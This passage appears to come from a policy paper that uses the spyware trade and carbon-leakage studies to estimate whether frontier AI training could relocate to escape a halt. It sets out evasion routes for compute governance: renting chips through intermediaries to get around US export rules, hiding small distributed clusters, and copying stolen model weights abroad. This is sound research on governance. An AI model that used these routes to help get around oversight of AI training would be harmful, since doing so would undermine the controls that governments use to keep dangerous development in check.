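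The case is more useful as evidence about supply from a state that does not cooperate. Operation Zero is based in Russia, which belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and is supposed to apply the common control lists. But the broker advertises the Russian government as a customer, so that government has little reason to restrict it. According to the Treasury's press release, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale of U.S. Government Cyber Tools* (2026), Operation Zero has stated that it sells only to customers from non-NATO countries, and it passed the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. It has also tried to develop its own spyware. A customer whom Western vendors have to refuse could therefore buy from a Russian supplier without any Western company moving, although the Treasury does not name the buyer of the stolen tools or describe such a case.

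The broker Operation Zero came closer to relocating. Its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, set up a company in Dubai called Special Technology Services on 7 December 2024, according to the sanctions notice from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC, 2026). The State Department says that he expected the company to do business in Asia and the Middle East, and that it was "likely aimed in part" at getting round American sanctions on Russian bank accounts. If so, he was moving his sales and payments so that he could collect customers' money. The State Department's explanation does not mention export licensing. Operation Zero's headquarters stayed in St Petersburg.

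Azizjon Mamashoyev, an Uzbek who had worked with Operation Zero, created the second UAE company, Advance Security Solutions, in 2025, with addresses in Dubai and Tashkent. Like Operation Zero, it offered rewards for exploits against American software. It looks more like an associate's own brokerage than a branch of the Russian firm. The United States sanctioned both UAE companies, along with Operation Zero, Zelenyuk and three other people, on the day of Williams's sentence. Both companies already existed, so neither was set up in response to those sanctions.

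### Controls that follow the person

American arms-export law still applied to the DarkMatter defendants after they left the country, because they were Americans. They worked in the UAE for an Emirati company and an Emirati agency, so a rule based on where they worked or who owned the firm would not have covered them. The case shows that a state can enforce an export rule based on nationality. Israel also has such a rule on paper, and a halt on frontier training might apply one to researchers.

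Enforcement was slow, though, and the financial penalty was mild. The men started at DarkMatter in January 2016 and settled more than five and a half years later. Each agreed to pay only the minimum amount he had gained from the work after federal income tax, as recorded in the agreement. If a hacker gains G, has a probability p of being caught, and expects to repay only G if caught, his expected profit is (1 − p)G, which is positive unless he is certain to be caught. Deterrence therefore has to come from the threat of prison and the loss of future work, which matter most to people who want to go home or keep American clients.

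Nationality can also change. Gericke stopped being an American citizen in February 2017, more than a year and a half before he left the hacking work, and his duty to obtain a licence may have ended with his citizenship. The second charge, conspiracy to commit computer and access-device fraud, did not depend on nationality, because the operation had used servers in the United States and stolen login details issued by American companies. Prosecutors were in a stronger position because they could rely on the operation's ties to the United States as well as his nationality.

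The larger gap is that the rule does not cover people of other nationalities. DarkMatter recruited around the world, and its staff included people who were neither American nor Emirati. The United States could punish its own citizens for teaching such a team, but it had no similar power over the colleagues who had learned from them. DeSombre Bernsen finds that the United States itself relies on foreign talent for zero-days and that China is increasingly recruiting in the Middle East and East Asia. A nationality rule adopted by a few states would cover only some of the people who do this work.

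Sanctions can reach foreigners whom export law does not cover. Zelenyuk can't escape them by registering another company, because the Treasury's rules also block any entity, in any country, that is at least half owned by sanctioned people. The rules do not automatically block a business owned by a former associate who is not sanctioned. To reach Advance Security Solutions, OFAC sanctioned Mamashoyev by name and then listed the company as his, and it would have to do the same for the next associate who starts a company alone.

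## How much activity moved, and how much stopped?

An Israeli executive told Globes that anyone could open a company abroad within five minutes. If he was right, nearly everything a control stops in one country starts again in another. Individual cases cannot settle this, because each shows that some activity moved or stopped, but not how much did overall.

### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the increase in an activity abroad caused by a control, divided by the decrease at home caused by the same control:

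leakage rate = increase abroad caused by the control ÷ decrease at home caused by the control

Suppose a state stops licensing spyware exports to certain customers, and its vendors lose 100 units of sales. Because of the control, 40 units reappear abroad. The leakage rate is 40 ÷ 100, or 40 per cent, and total sales fall by 60 units. At a rate of 100 per cent, the control would have no effect on total sales, and above that it would increase them. The claim that vendors simply relocate implies a rate close to 100 per cent.

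Establishing what the control caused is the hard part. Suppose that sales abroad rose by 70 units in the same period, but 30 of those sales would have happened anyway because more governments were buying spyware. The leakage rate is still 40 per cent, but an analyst who only compared sales before and after the control would put it at 70 per cent.

Leakage can also happen without relocation. A customer whose Israeli supplier cannot get a licence may buy from a Greek vendor that has been in business for years. If a vendor moves for tax reasons and keeps the same customers, its move is not leakage, because the control did not cause it.

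### When a vendor would move

A vendor has a financial reason to relocate when:

expected profit abroad − cost of moving − expected cost of being pursued there > profit at home under the control

All four amounts cover the same period, for instance five years. Profit at home is what the vendor can still earn from its own country's police and from the exports its government approves. Paragon had always sold to Western democracies, so Israel's refusals cost it little and it had no need to leave. Expected profit abroad depends mostly on whether the host state would allow the sales that the home state refuses.

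The cost of moving includes persuading engineers to come, for example with the doubled pay on offer in Barcelona, and rewriting code that the vendor cannot lawfully take along. The expected loss from being pursued is the probability that some government acts against the vendor, multiplied by what the vendor would then lose through sanctions, prosecution or frozen accounts.

Alder, the invented vendor whose home state refused it a licence, might expect to earn 15 million euros abroad over five years and 4 million at home. Moving would cost 6 million. Alder thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being sanctioned, which would cost it 20 million, so the expected cost of sanctions is 4 million. Moving is worth 15 − 6 − 4 = 5 million, more than the 4 million from staying, so Alder leaves. If the chance of sanctions rises to 30 per cent, moving is worth only 3 million, so Alder stays.

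Alder could also close, which in this simple version earns and costs nothing. Suppose the home state refuses so many licences that Alder would lose money by staying. Alder will now leave even with a 30 per cent chance of sanctions, because moving is still worth 3 million. With a 50 per cent chance, moving is worth minus 1 million, so Alder closes. Tighter licensing makes staying less attractive, but whether the vendor moves or closes depends on the other three terms.

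Real vendors may also be unable to afford a move that would eventually be profitable. Nemesis reportedly closed because it could no longer afford its programmers, so it probably couldn't have paid to relocate them.

The condition applies to each part of a business separately, which may be why Intellexa's developers apparently stayed in Europe when the company began shipping from Dubai.

Firms in the same industry will also differ in whether they relocate. Martin, Muuls and colleagues (2014), in *Industry compensation under relocation risk*, study the EU's carbon market, which gives carbon-intensive industries free emission permits to discourage them from leaving. They treat relocation as a probability that varies from firm to firm, and argue that compensation should go where it most reduces the expected damage from relocation. By that logic, a firm that would stay anyway should receive nothing,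 however much it emits.

### Carbon leakage as a benchmark

Economists have much better data on leakage from climate policy than anyone has on spyware. When a state charges its industries for their emissions, production may shift to states that do not, and emissions there may rise. This leakage is closely related to the pollution-haven hypothesis, which holds that polluting industries move to countries with weak environmental rules.

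*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of systems in which a government caps total emissions and firms trade permits. Some studies use economic models to predict a system's effects, and others look for those effects in data collected afterwards.

Across 25 modelling studies, estimates of the carbon leakage rate ranged from −8.25 to 90 per cent, with a mean of about 27 per cent. A negative rate means emissions abroad also fell, which can happen if cleaner technology spreads. Some of the variation comes from the choice of model, since models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower ones. Measures against leakage, such as a carbon charge on imports, lowered the estimates by about 9 percentage points. The level of the carbon price made almost no difference to the estimates.

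The estimated leakage rate also fell by almost 5 percentage points for each additional 10 per cent of world emissions that a system covered. Which countries join can matter more than how many. In a model by Paroussos and colleagues (2015), which Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28 to 3 per cent if China joins the EU's efforts.

Studies of what actually happened found less leakage in goods. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade and found no statistically significant effect. They also found none across four studies of whether companies shifted emissions to their own plants outside the regulated area, although companies in China's pilot schemes did shift emissions this way.

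Investment did move, and the pooled effect from four studies was clearly positive. Studies of French and German firms found the effect strongest in trade-intensive sectors and in "footloose" industries, which have little heavy equipment to move. Even China's pilot schemes, with an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne, pushed investment elsewhere. Some of these studies count new subsidiaries rather than emissions, so their results are not leakage rates.

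Leakage can occur without anyone moving. When north-eastern American states capped emissions from power stations, power companies there imported more electricity from gas-fired plants outside the region. Those plants already existed, so the buyers only had to change supplier. A government that cannot get Israeli spyware may also be able to switch to an existing supplier elsewhere.

Two OECD working papers estimate carbon leakage rates from observed data. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median rate is about 3 per cent, but the mean is 14 per cent because a minority of sectors and countries have much higher rates than the rest. Rates are particularly high in basic metals and in small open economies. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate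 of about 13 per cent for cement and steel.

These figures may be low partly because governments were lenient with the industries most likely to leave. Most of the trade studies cover the first three phases of the EU system, when vulnerable industries received generous free permits and so had little reason to move.

A spyware vendor can relocate more easily than a steelworks, and a refused licence loses it the whole sale, whereas a carbon price only makes steel more expensive to produce. This suggests that a larger share of activity would move abroad in spyware than in a typical manufacturing sector. But a spyware vendor may face sanctions or prosecution at home, while a steelmaker that opens a plant abroad usually breaks no law.

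The carbon studies therefore cannot be used to estimate how often spyware firms relocate, but they are evidence against assuming that regulated firms normally leave. They also suggest that existing firms may stay while new ones start elsewhere. NSO fits that pattern, since it remained in Israel while one of its researchers went to Spain to help found Defense Prime.

### Why the spyware record gives no rate

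Calculating a leakage rate for spyware would require sales figures for both the numerator and the denominator, and no public series exists for either. The *Mythical Beasts* lists of companies are poor substitutes because they over-represent publicly exposed vendors and probably miss some closures.

Counts of known departures can overstate how much activity moved. In an invented example, ten vendors leave a country's market, five by moving and five by closing. Journalists find four of the five that moved, because a chain of companies across several countries attracts attention, but they notice only one of the closures. Relocation then accounts for four of the five known departures, although the true share is half.

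Leakage can also be underestimated, because some moves go undiscovered where company registers are closed to the public. Undiscovered closures would cause an overestimate, and nobody knows whether they are more or less common than undiscovered moves.

Even a complete list would not separate the effects of controls that coincided, as the American and Israeli measures of November 2021 did.

### How strong is the causal evidence in each case?

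The evidence linking a move or closure to a control is much stronger in some documented cases than in others. It is strong if a decision-maker named the control as a reason at the time. It is moderate if participants or officials blame a control and the dates fit, but those people have an interest in the matter or no court has tested their account. It is weak if it is little more than timing or unsupported inference. In two cases, the evidence suggests that export controls were not the cause.

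| Case | What moved or stopped | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team, 2014 | Planned company outside the Wassenaar states, never created | Chief executive's email | Strong |
| FinFisher, 2015 | Named seller of spyware to Turkey, on paper | Prosecutors' account; contract signed weeks after the control | Moderate |
| Nemesis, 2022 | Company closed | Industry sources describe refused licences | Moderate |
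| QuaDream, 2023 | Company closed | Its own court filing; contrast with Paragon | Moderate |
| Operation Zero, 2024 | Sales and payments company opened in Dubai | US State Department links it to bank sanctions | Moderate |
| QuaDream and InReach, 2017 | Sales through a Cypriot company | Post asking about "indirect" exporting | Weak |
| VUPEN, 2015 | Founders' business moved to the United States | Timing; founder gave a commercial reason for the new firm | Weak |
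| DarkMatter, 2016 | Hacking contract and staff changed employer | Licence conditions no longer observed; UAE's motive unknown | Weak |
| NSO, 2022 | 150 jobs cut | Two controls and a scandal coincided | Weak |
| Intellexa, 2023–24 | Shipments from Dubai; new companies | Timing | Weak |
| Israeli teams in Barcelona | Vulnerability researchers | Unnamed sources; higher pay also on offer | Weak |
| Amesys, about 2012 | Related company in Dubai | Came before the Wassenaar decision | Against |
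| Intellexa, 2019–20 | Operations moved from Cyprus to Greece | Followed publicity and a police investigation | Against |

None of the five best-supported cases involves a team of developers that moved. Skilled people moved to Barcelona, but the evidence that controls caused this is weak.

This pattern may partly reflect who is willing to talk. Engineers who left to avoid licensing have good reason to stay silent, so some of the cases that look weak may be stronger examples of evasion than anyone can prove.

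Vendors did not always relocate. Some closed, and others stayed and sold to customers their governments would approve. Customers who were refused may have found other suppliers, but nobody has traced what the governments that lost access to QuaDream bought next.

Counting cases would not give a leakage rate either, because vendors differ so much in size. Circles reportedly sold more than $100 million of surveillance technology a year at its peak, while the disputed sales through InReach came to perhaps $6.6 million over a longer period. If Circles had moved and fifteen firms with sales like InReach's had closed, 15 of the 16 firms would have stopped, but about half of the sales would have continued abroad.

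### Google's count of zero-days

The best public indicator of total activity is Google's yearly count of the zero-days that attackers exploited. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. For the first time, they attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

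Google counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 and could attribute 42 of them. Vendors definitely or probably used 18 of the 42, and state groups 15, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) gives only the firm attributions, 15 to vendors and 12 to state groups.

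The number of zero-days linked to the vendors has fluctuated. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) counted 37 zero-days in browsers and mobile devices in 2023 and linked at least 23 of them to the vendors. In 2024, Google could attribute 34 zero-days, according to the cybersecurity news site Security Affairs, and The Record reported that the vendors' customers exploited only eight of these.

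The 2025 figure is good evidence that the trade was still alive ten years after the EU began to apply the Wassenaar entries and four years after the American and Israeli measures of November 2021. Intellexa was among the vendors still active. "Sanctioned but Still Spying", published by Google's researchers in December 2025, describes Intellexa's continued use of zero-days. It is excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted* (2025).

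None of this shows how much activity moved. Google's totals do not separate vendors by country, so a flaw used by a company that never left Milan counts the same as one used by a company that moved to Dubai. They also count flaws rather than sales, and a vendor may use one exploit for twenty customers or need several to break into a single phone.

The number of flaws per break-in is also changing. Charrier and colleagues write that several exploit chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws, which inflated the zero-day count. As phone makers strengthen their defences, attackers sometimes have to combine more flaws to get the same access. The number of zero-days can therefore rise even if vendors sell no more spyware.

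Google can count only the zero-days that someone detects and discloses. It could not attribute more than half of those from 2025, and its researchers think that vendors have become better at hiding their work, so some of the fall between 2023 and 2024 may have been concealment. Investigators also recovered more complete exploit chains in 2025 than in earlier years, which would have raised the count even if the vendors had changed nothing. Totals for past years also change as researchers discover older attacks. Google first reported 97 zero-days for 2023 and now reports 100.

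Even a perfect count of activity would not be enough to calculate the leakage rate. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a control removes 100 units of sales at home and none reappear abroad, while approved customers buy 100 more units for unrelated reasons. Total activity is unchanged, yet the leakage rate is zero. The total would also be unchanged if all 100 units had reappeared abroad and demand had not grown, but the leakage rate would then be 100 per cent.

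### What data would give a rate

Licensing records would show how much a control stopped at home. Graham and colleagues repeat an earlier recommendation that governments audit and publish export licences. Besides the approvals, researchers would need the refusals, with the customer, product, value and date of each. These records would omit sales for which vendors never sought a licence because they expected a refusal, so vendors' own records of lost customers would help too.

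Measuring the increase abroad would require checking whether each refused customer bought a similar tool within, say, two years, and from whom. A purchase from a relocated vendor or a firm founded by emigrants would be evidence of relocation. If the customer bought from an established foreign competitor instead, the sale could still be leakage, but without any relocation. Purchasing records and shipping data could identify some of these sales, and scans for spyware servers could show which systems went into use.

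Researchers would also need to estimate what would have happened without the control. Customers that a licensing office still approved could serve as a comparison group if they were otherwise similar to those it refused. If purchases from foreign vendors grew by 10 per cent among approved customers and 50 per cent among refused ones, the difference would be a first estimate of the control's effect.

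To learn whether engineers moved, researchers would need employment histories for the few dozen people who find the most valuable software flaws, including those who left the trade. Researchers who looked only for spyware developers abroad could easily miss someone who stopped that work and now tests software for a bank.

Israel's export control agency, DECA, already has the most useful part of this evidence, because it knows which sales it refused after November 2021. Israeli intelligence may well know what some of the would-be buyers bought instead.

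## What would have to move for frontier training to escape a halt?

The spyware trade does not provide a leakage rate that can be applied to AI, so a forecast for frontier training has to start from the relocation condition and what a developer would need to take abroad. A would-be Saudi buyer valued all of Hacking Team at 37 million euros. A single large AI data centre costs hundreds of times as much, and about 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A developer could, however, send its model files abroad overnight.

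### Chips

Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), puts the world's stock of AI chips at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Nvidia chips provide more than 60 per cent of the total computing power, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

A developer could fly chips anywhere in a day or two, but would struggle to get enough of them. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, chip production became a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute in 2026, and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A developer that left its hardware behind would have to compete with other buyers for new chips. If the United States and Taiwan joined the halt, they could forbid Nvidia and TSMC from supplying it. Chip makers know their direct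 customers, and customs officers see declared shipments, but neither necessarily knows where a reseller sends the chips next.

### Power and buildings

The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. It stood at 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 and about 470,000 that December. The largest site on Epoch AI's list is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computers. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Larger sites are under construction, including a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). These estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per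 cent of the time.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years for a data center to reach one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) from the start of construction. The one-year figure was the owner's projection for Colossus 2 and looks optimistic, since in April 2026, more than a year after work began, the site had less than 40 per cent of its present compute. A gigawatt site costs roughly $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

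Rahman (2026) writes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that frontier-scale data centres are too large and use too much power to hide. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, and Epoch AI combines sharper ones with building permits to date each stage of construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies the method abroad, to a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A satellite image can show roughly how much power a site could use, but not whether its computers are training a model or answering users' questions.

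### Engineers, weights and code

Engineers can move in days, but they may not have to. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, says in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that people who use AI chips "can dial in remotely". An engineer in Milan could start a training run in Malaysia, so a halt that applied to work done on a state's territory would have to specify whether the work is done where the engineer is or where the data centre is.

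It is unclear how many people a developer would need to move. Like the spyware trade, a frontier run may depend on a fairly small group of specialists, but it also needs people to keep the hardware working. Employers notice when staff resign, but the staff's home governments may not find out where they have gone, or may act slowly, as the United States did with its former intelligence staff at DarkMatter.

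A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored as ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Copying it over a 100-megabit home internet connection would take about 22 hours. The developer's security staff may be the only people able to notice, and nobody can recall a copy once it is abroad.

### Money and customers

Money also moves quickly, but few lenders can supply tens of billions of dollars, and they would want to know what they were funding. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. A developer that wanted to leave would therefore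 need someone to rent it compute or finance it, and most of the obvious candidates are American.

Customers would not have to move, because they can use a foreign model over the internet. But the halting states could forbid their companies to buy from a developer that had left, and could sanction the developer as the United States sanctioned Intellexa. A spyware vendor can survive on a few government contracts, but a frontier developer needs far more revenue, which would be hard to earn without the richest markets. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, although differences in products and prices probably account for some of the gap.

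| Input | Spyware vendor | Frontier developer | Who can see it move | Who controls supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ordinary servers, available anywhere | Tens of thousands or more; days to ship, but new supply is scarce | Chip makers, customs, data-centre owners | Nvidia, TSMC and their governments |
| Power and buildings | An office | About 1 to 3.6 years for a gigawatt site | Anyone with satellite images | Utilities and the host state |
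| Engineers | A small team; days | Number unclear; days, or remote work | Employers, sometimes governments | The engineers themselves |
| Code and weights | Spyware and exploits; minutes | Weights and training code; hours | Perhaps only the developer | The developer, unless the weights are open |
| Money | Millions of dollars; days | Tens of billions for a new site; months of negotiation | Banks, investors | Investors and large cloud companies |
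| Customers | A few governments | Many companies and individuals; no need to move | Banks, customers' governments | Governments that can ban purchases |

A spyware vendor mostly needs software and skilled people, and both can move quickly. A frontier developer's software and people can move quickly too, so the case that frontier training would relocate less than spyware vendors depends almost entirely on hardware.

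### Where the hardware is

Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. It estimates that 72 per cent of compute is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counts known large systems instead, put the shares at about 75 and 15 per cent in March 2025.

According to the customs figures, about 18 per cent of the compute is outside the United States and China. Applied to Stanford's total, that share is roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, twice as much as in Colossus 2, though it is spread among many sites and owners. A halt that only those two countries joined would not cover any of it.

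| Site | State | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Not listed | 280,000 (April 2026) | 490,000 in October 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | Alibaba | 130,000 (January 2026) | None listed |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | Oracle | 84,000 (May 2026) | None listed |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei | 81,000 (November 2026) | 141,000 in early 2028 |
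| Start Campus Sines | Portugal | Nscale | 32,000 (April 2026) | 470,000 in September 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 | None (November 2025) | 250,000 in December 2026; 2 million in January 2028 |

The figures come from Epoch AI, with those for Horinger taken from its *Huawei Horinger*. None of these sites is close to the size of Colossus 2, but a frontier run does not need a site that large. Epoch AI writes that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. The Malaysian site had more compute in April 2026 than the world's largest site had in February 2025.

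An American rule on chip owners would cover Oracle's machines in Indonesia but not those of G42, an Emirati company. Washington could still reach the Emirati site through the American origin of its chips or through OpenAI, the planned user.

### Renting or building

Under the relocation condition, a developer's choice depends heavily on whether it can rent a data centre abroad or has to build one. Suppose the home state of a developer called Birch joins a halt. Over the next four years, Birch may no longer train frontier models at home, but it can sell its existing ones and expects to earn $10 billion from them.

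Suppose first that a state outside the halt already has large data centres with free capacity. Birch could rent one within weeks and earn $40 billion after rent. Moving its staff and setting up a new company would cost $3 billion. Birch sees a 40 per cent chance that the halting states will act against it, which would cost it $50 billion, so the expected cost of such action is $20 billion. Birch therefore expects to gain 40 − 3 − 20 = $17 billion by moving, so it leaves.

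Now suppose Birch has to build a site. A gigawatt site costs $30 billion and takes two years, so Birch sells its new model for only half the period and earns $20 billion. The construction is visible from space, and the halting states have two years to respond, which raises the chance of pursuit to 80 per cent and its expected cost to $40 billion. Moving is now worth 20 − 33 − 40 = −$53 billion, so Birch stays. If the host government paid for the site, moving would still be worth −$23 billion. Birch would leave only if the host could also protect it from most of the expected pursuit, for example by finding customers and chips that the halting states could not cut off.

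The amounts are invented, but the contrast does not depend much on them. An export control applies to deliveries, so it can keep chips from reaching a building site but cannot recall chips already abroad. Each large data centre that opens in a country outside a future halt makes renting easier. If the Emirati site grows as planned, renting abroad would be much more tempting under a halt that began in 2028 without the UAE than under one that began today.

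Companies other than the leading developers hold much of the world's AI compute, so some of it might be for rent, although most of it presumably has other users. Training could also escape a halt without Birch moving, because a local developer could rent the same machines.

### Training over several sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading out a training run. In distributed training, one company links several of its large data centres. In decentralised training, many participants pool smaller machines over the internet, and nobody controls the whole network.

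Developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it predicts that developers will build bigger single sites first. Satellites could still find each site, but a run spread over six states might stay below the legal compute limit in every one of them unless the rule counted the run as a whole.

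Decentralised training is much harder to detect, but by December 2025 the largest such runs had used only about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculated that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but thought this unlikely within the decade because the networks would struggle to gather enough hardware.

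That forecast assumes that the frontier keeps moving. If a halt stopped it, the networks, growing 20-fold a year, would close a thousandfold gap in about 2.3 years (ln(1,000)/ln(20)). I doubt they could keep growing that fast. Epoch AI compares them with the largest volunteer computing project and with Bitcoin, and concludes that they could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, a range too wide to settle the question.

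Rahman considers a richer evader, who buys chips and hides them in groups of at most 16 H100-equivalents, linked by ordinary internet connections. In the simulation, a run can last about two years. The hardware would cost $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. Training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The largest of these runs would be very inefficient. Small groups of chips have too little memory for a model of the right size, so the evader would have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. By Rahman's own adjustment, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model no better than one from an efficient run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one place, about a third of GPT-5's compute. That hardly supports the paper's conclusion that hidden hardware could produce models "as capable as current frontier models".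 The largest real run with these methods used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and the simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model to runs with up to 250 times as many.

The results are more worrying for a halt with a low compute limit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only two of the hidden groups, and at that size the simulation is closer to scales that have been tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

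### Chips made outside the halt

A state that makes its own chips, such as China, could keep training even if every foreign supplier refused to sell to it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Some of those chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained from smugglers. With Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

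The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. By Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase would be enough to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output, though Nvidia's output is also growing.

Comparisons with Nvidia help in judging who will lead an open race, but under a halt it matters more whether an outsider has enough chips for one dangerous training run. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 equals about 60 per cent of Colossus 2. The computing power usable for training is probably lower, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and its customers need many of the chips to serve users. Still, the Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*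 examines whether that claim is plausible. If China stayed outside a halt, its shortage of chips would slow frontier training there but might well not prevent it.

### Stolen and open weights

An outsider with a copy of an existing model can skip the expensive first stage of training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a closed one would have to be leaked or stolen, as exploits were stolen from Trenchant. If a halt begins only after a model shows a specified danger sign, that model's weights already exist, and anyone who stole them would have the capability that triggered the halt.

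The thief could also improve the model through reinforcement learning. Pretraining, the first and usually most compute-intensive stage, requires constant communication between chips. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because separate machines can generate attempts at a task and send back only the results. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used more than 800 groups of machines in this way to train an existing model with 32 billion parameters.

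Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on pretraining compute would become less effective as developers turned to reasoning methods. A halt whose wording also covers reinforcement learning after pretraining avoids that gap, but inspectors would still have to find workloads that may be smaller and more scattered than a pretraining run.

### Better algorithms

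Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Effective compute takes account of this by multiplying the compute that a run uses by the efficiency of its algorithms. Suppose that the last frontier run before a halt used an amount C, that outsiders can use C/10, and that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years the outsiders' effective compute is (C/10) × gᵗ. It equals C when gᵗ = 10, so:

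t = ln(10) ÷ ln(g)

Rahman uses a rate of 3 for pretraining, taken from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, outsiders catch up in about 2.1 years. The rates of 6 and 16 in the table are hypothetical and show the effect of faster progress. Rahman assumes a rate of 1.5 if a strict treaty slows research.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Years to catch up, hardware fixed | Years to catch up, hardware doubling yearly |
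|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A halt might itself lower g, because many of the researchers who find better methods work for the developers that would have to stop, and they need large amounts of compute for their experiments. But if the halting states still allowed smaller runs and open publication, outsiders could keep using discoveries made there. Nobody has measured g under a halt, and the difference between a g of 3 and a g of 1.5 amounts to more than three and a half years.

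Assuming that outsiders' hardware stays fixed also probably understates how fast they could catch up. The compute in AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Even if outsiders only doubled their compute each year, they would catch up in 1.3 years at a g of 3.

They could also train for longer. At present, runs longer than about four and a half months make little sense, because a later run on better chips and algorithms would overtake them. Rahman calculates that runs of up to about two years would be worthwhile under a treaty that slowed progress. In that time, a tenth of the chips could do slightly more than half the computing that the original cluster did in four and a half months.

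The formula assumes that an efficiency gain is equally useful at every scale, and it omits the time the outsiders' own training run would take. With equal effective compute, the outsiders would also get roughly the model that the halting states already had, so they would need longer to train a more dangerous one.

The formula roughly estimates how much delay comes from keeping hardware away from outsiders. With g at 3 and hardware fixed, each further tenfold cut in their compute adds 2.1 years, so outsiders with a hundredth of C would need 4.2 years to repeat the halted run.

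## Has AI training already moved to avoid controls?

The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. Chinese companies have instead used these chips in other countries, and some companies reportedly train models there. This is the closest evidence on whether AI training moves when a government restricts it, although the companies went abroad to get chips, not to escape a ban on training.

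### How renting got round the chip controls

The first controls depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could have a subsidiary in Singapore buy for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, closed that route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. Since then a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). China belongs to that group, and so did Cyprus in 2023, according to the list in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

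Suppose Cedar, an invented developer in Beijing, wants to use 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia. If its Malaysian subsidiary buys them, the 2023 rule covers the sale because the parent company is headquartered in China, and BIS would probably refuse a licence. If a Malaysian company buys the chips and rents time on them to Cedar, the rule doesn't cover the sale on that ground, because the buyer has no Chinese parent. Cedar's engineers can then send in code and data and get back a trained model without Cedar receiving any chips.

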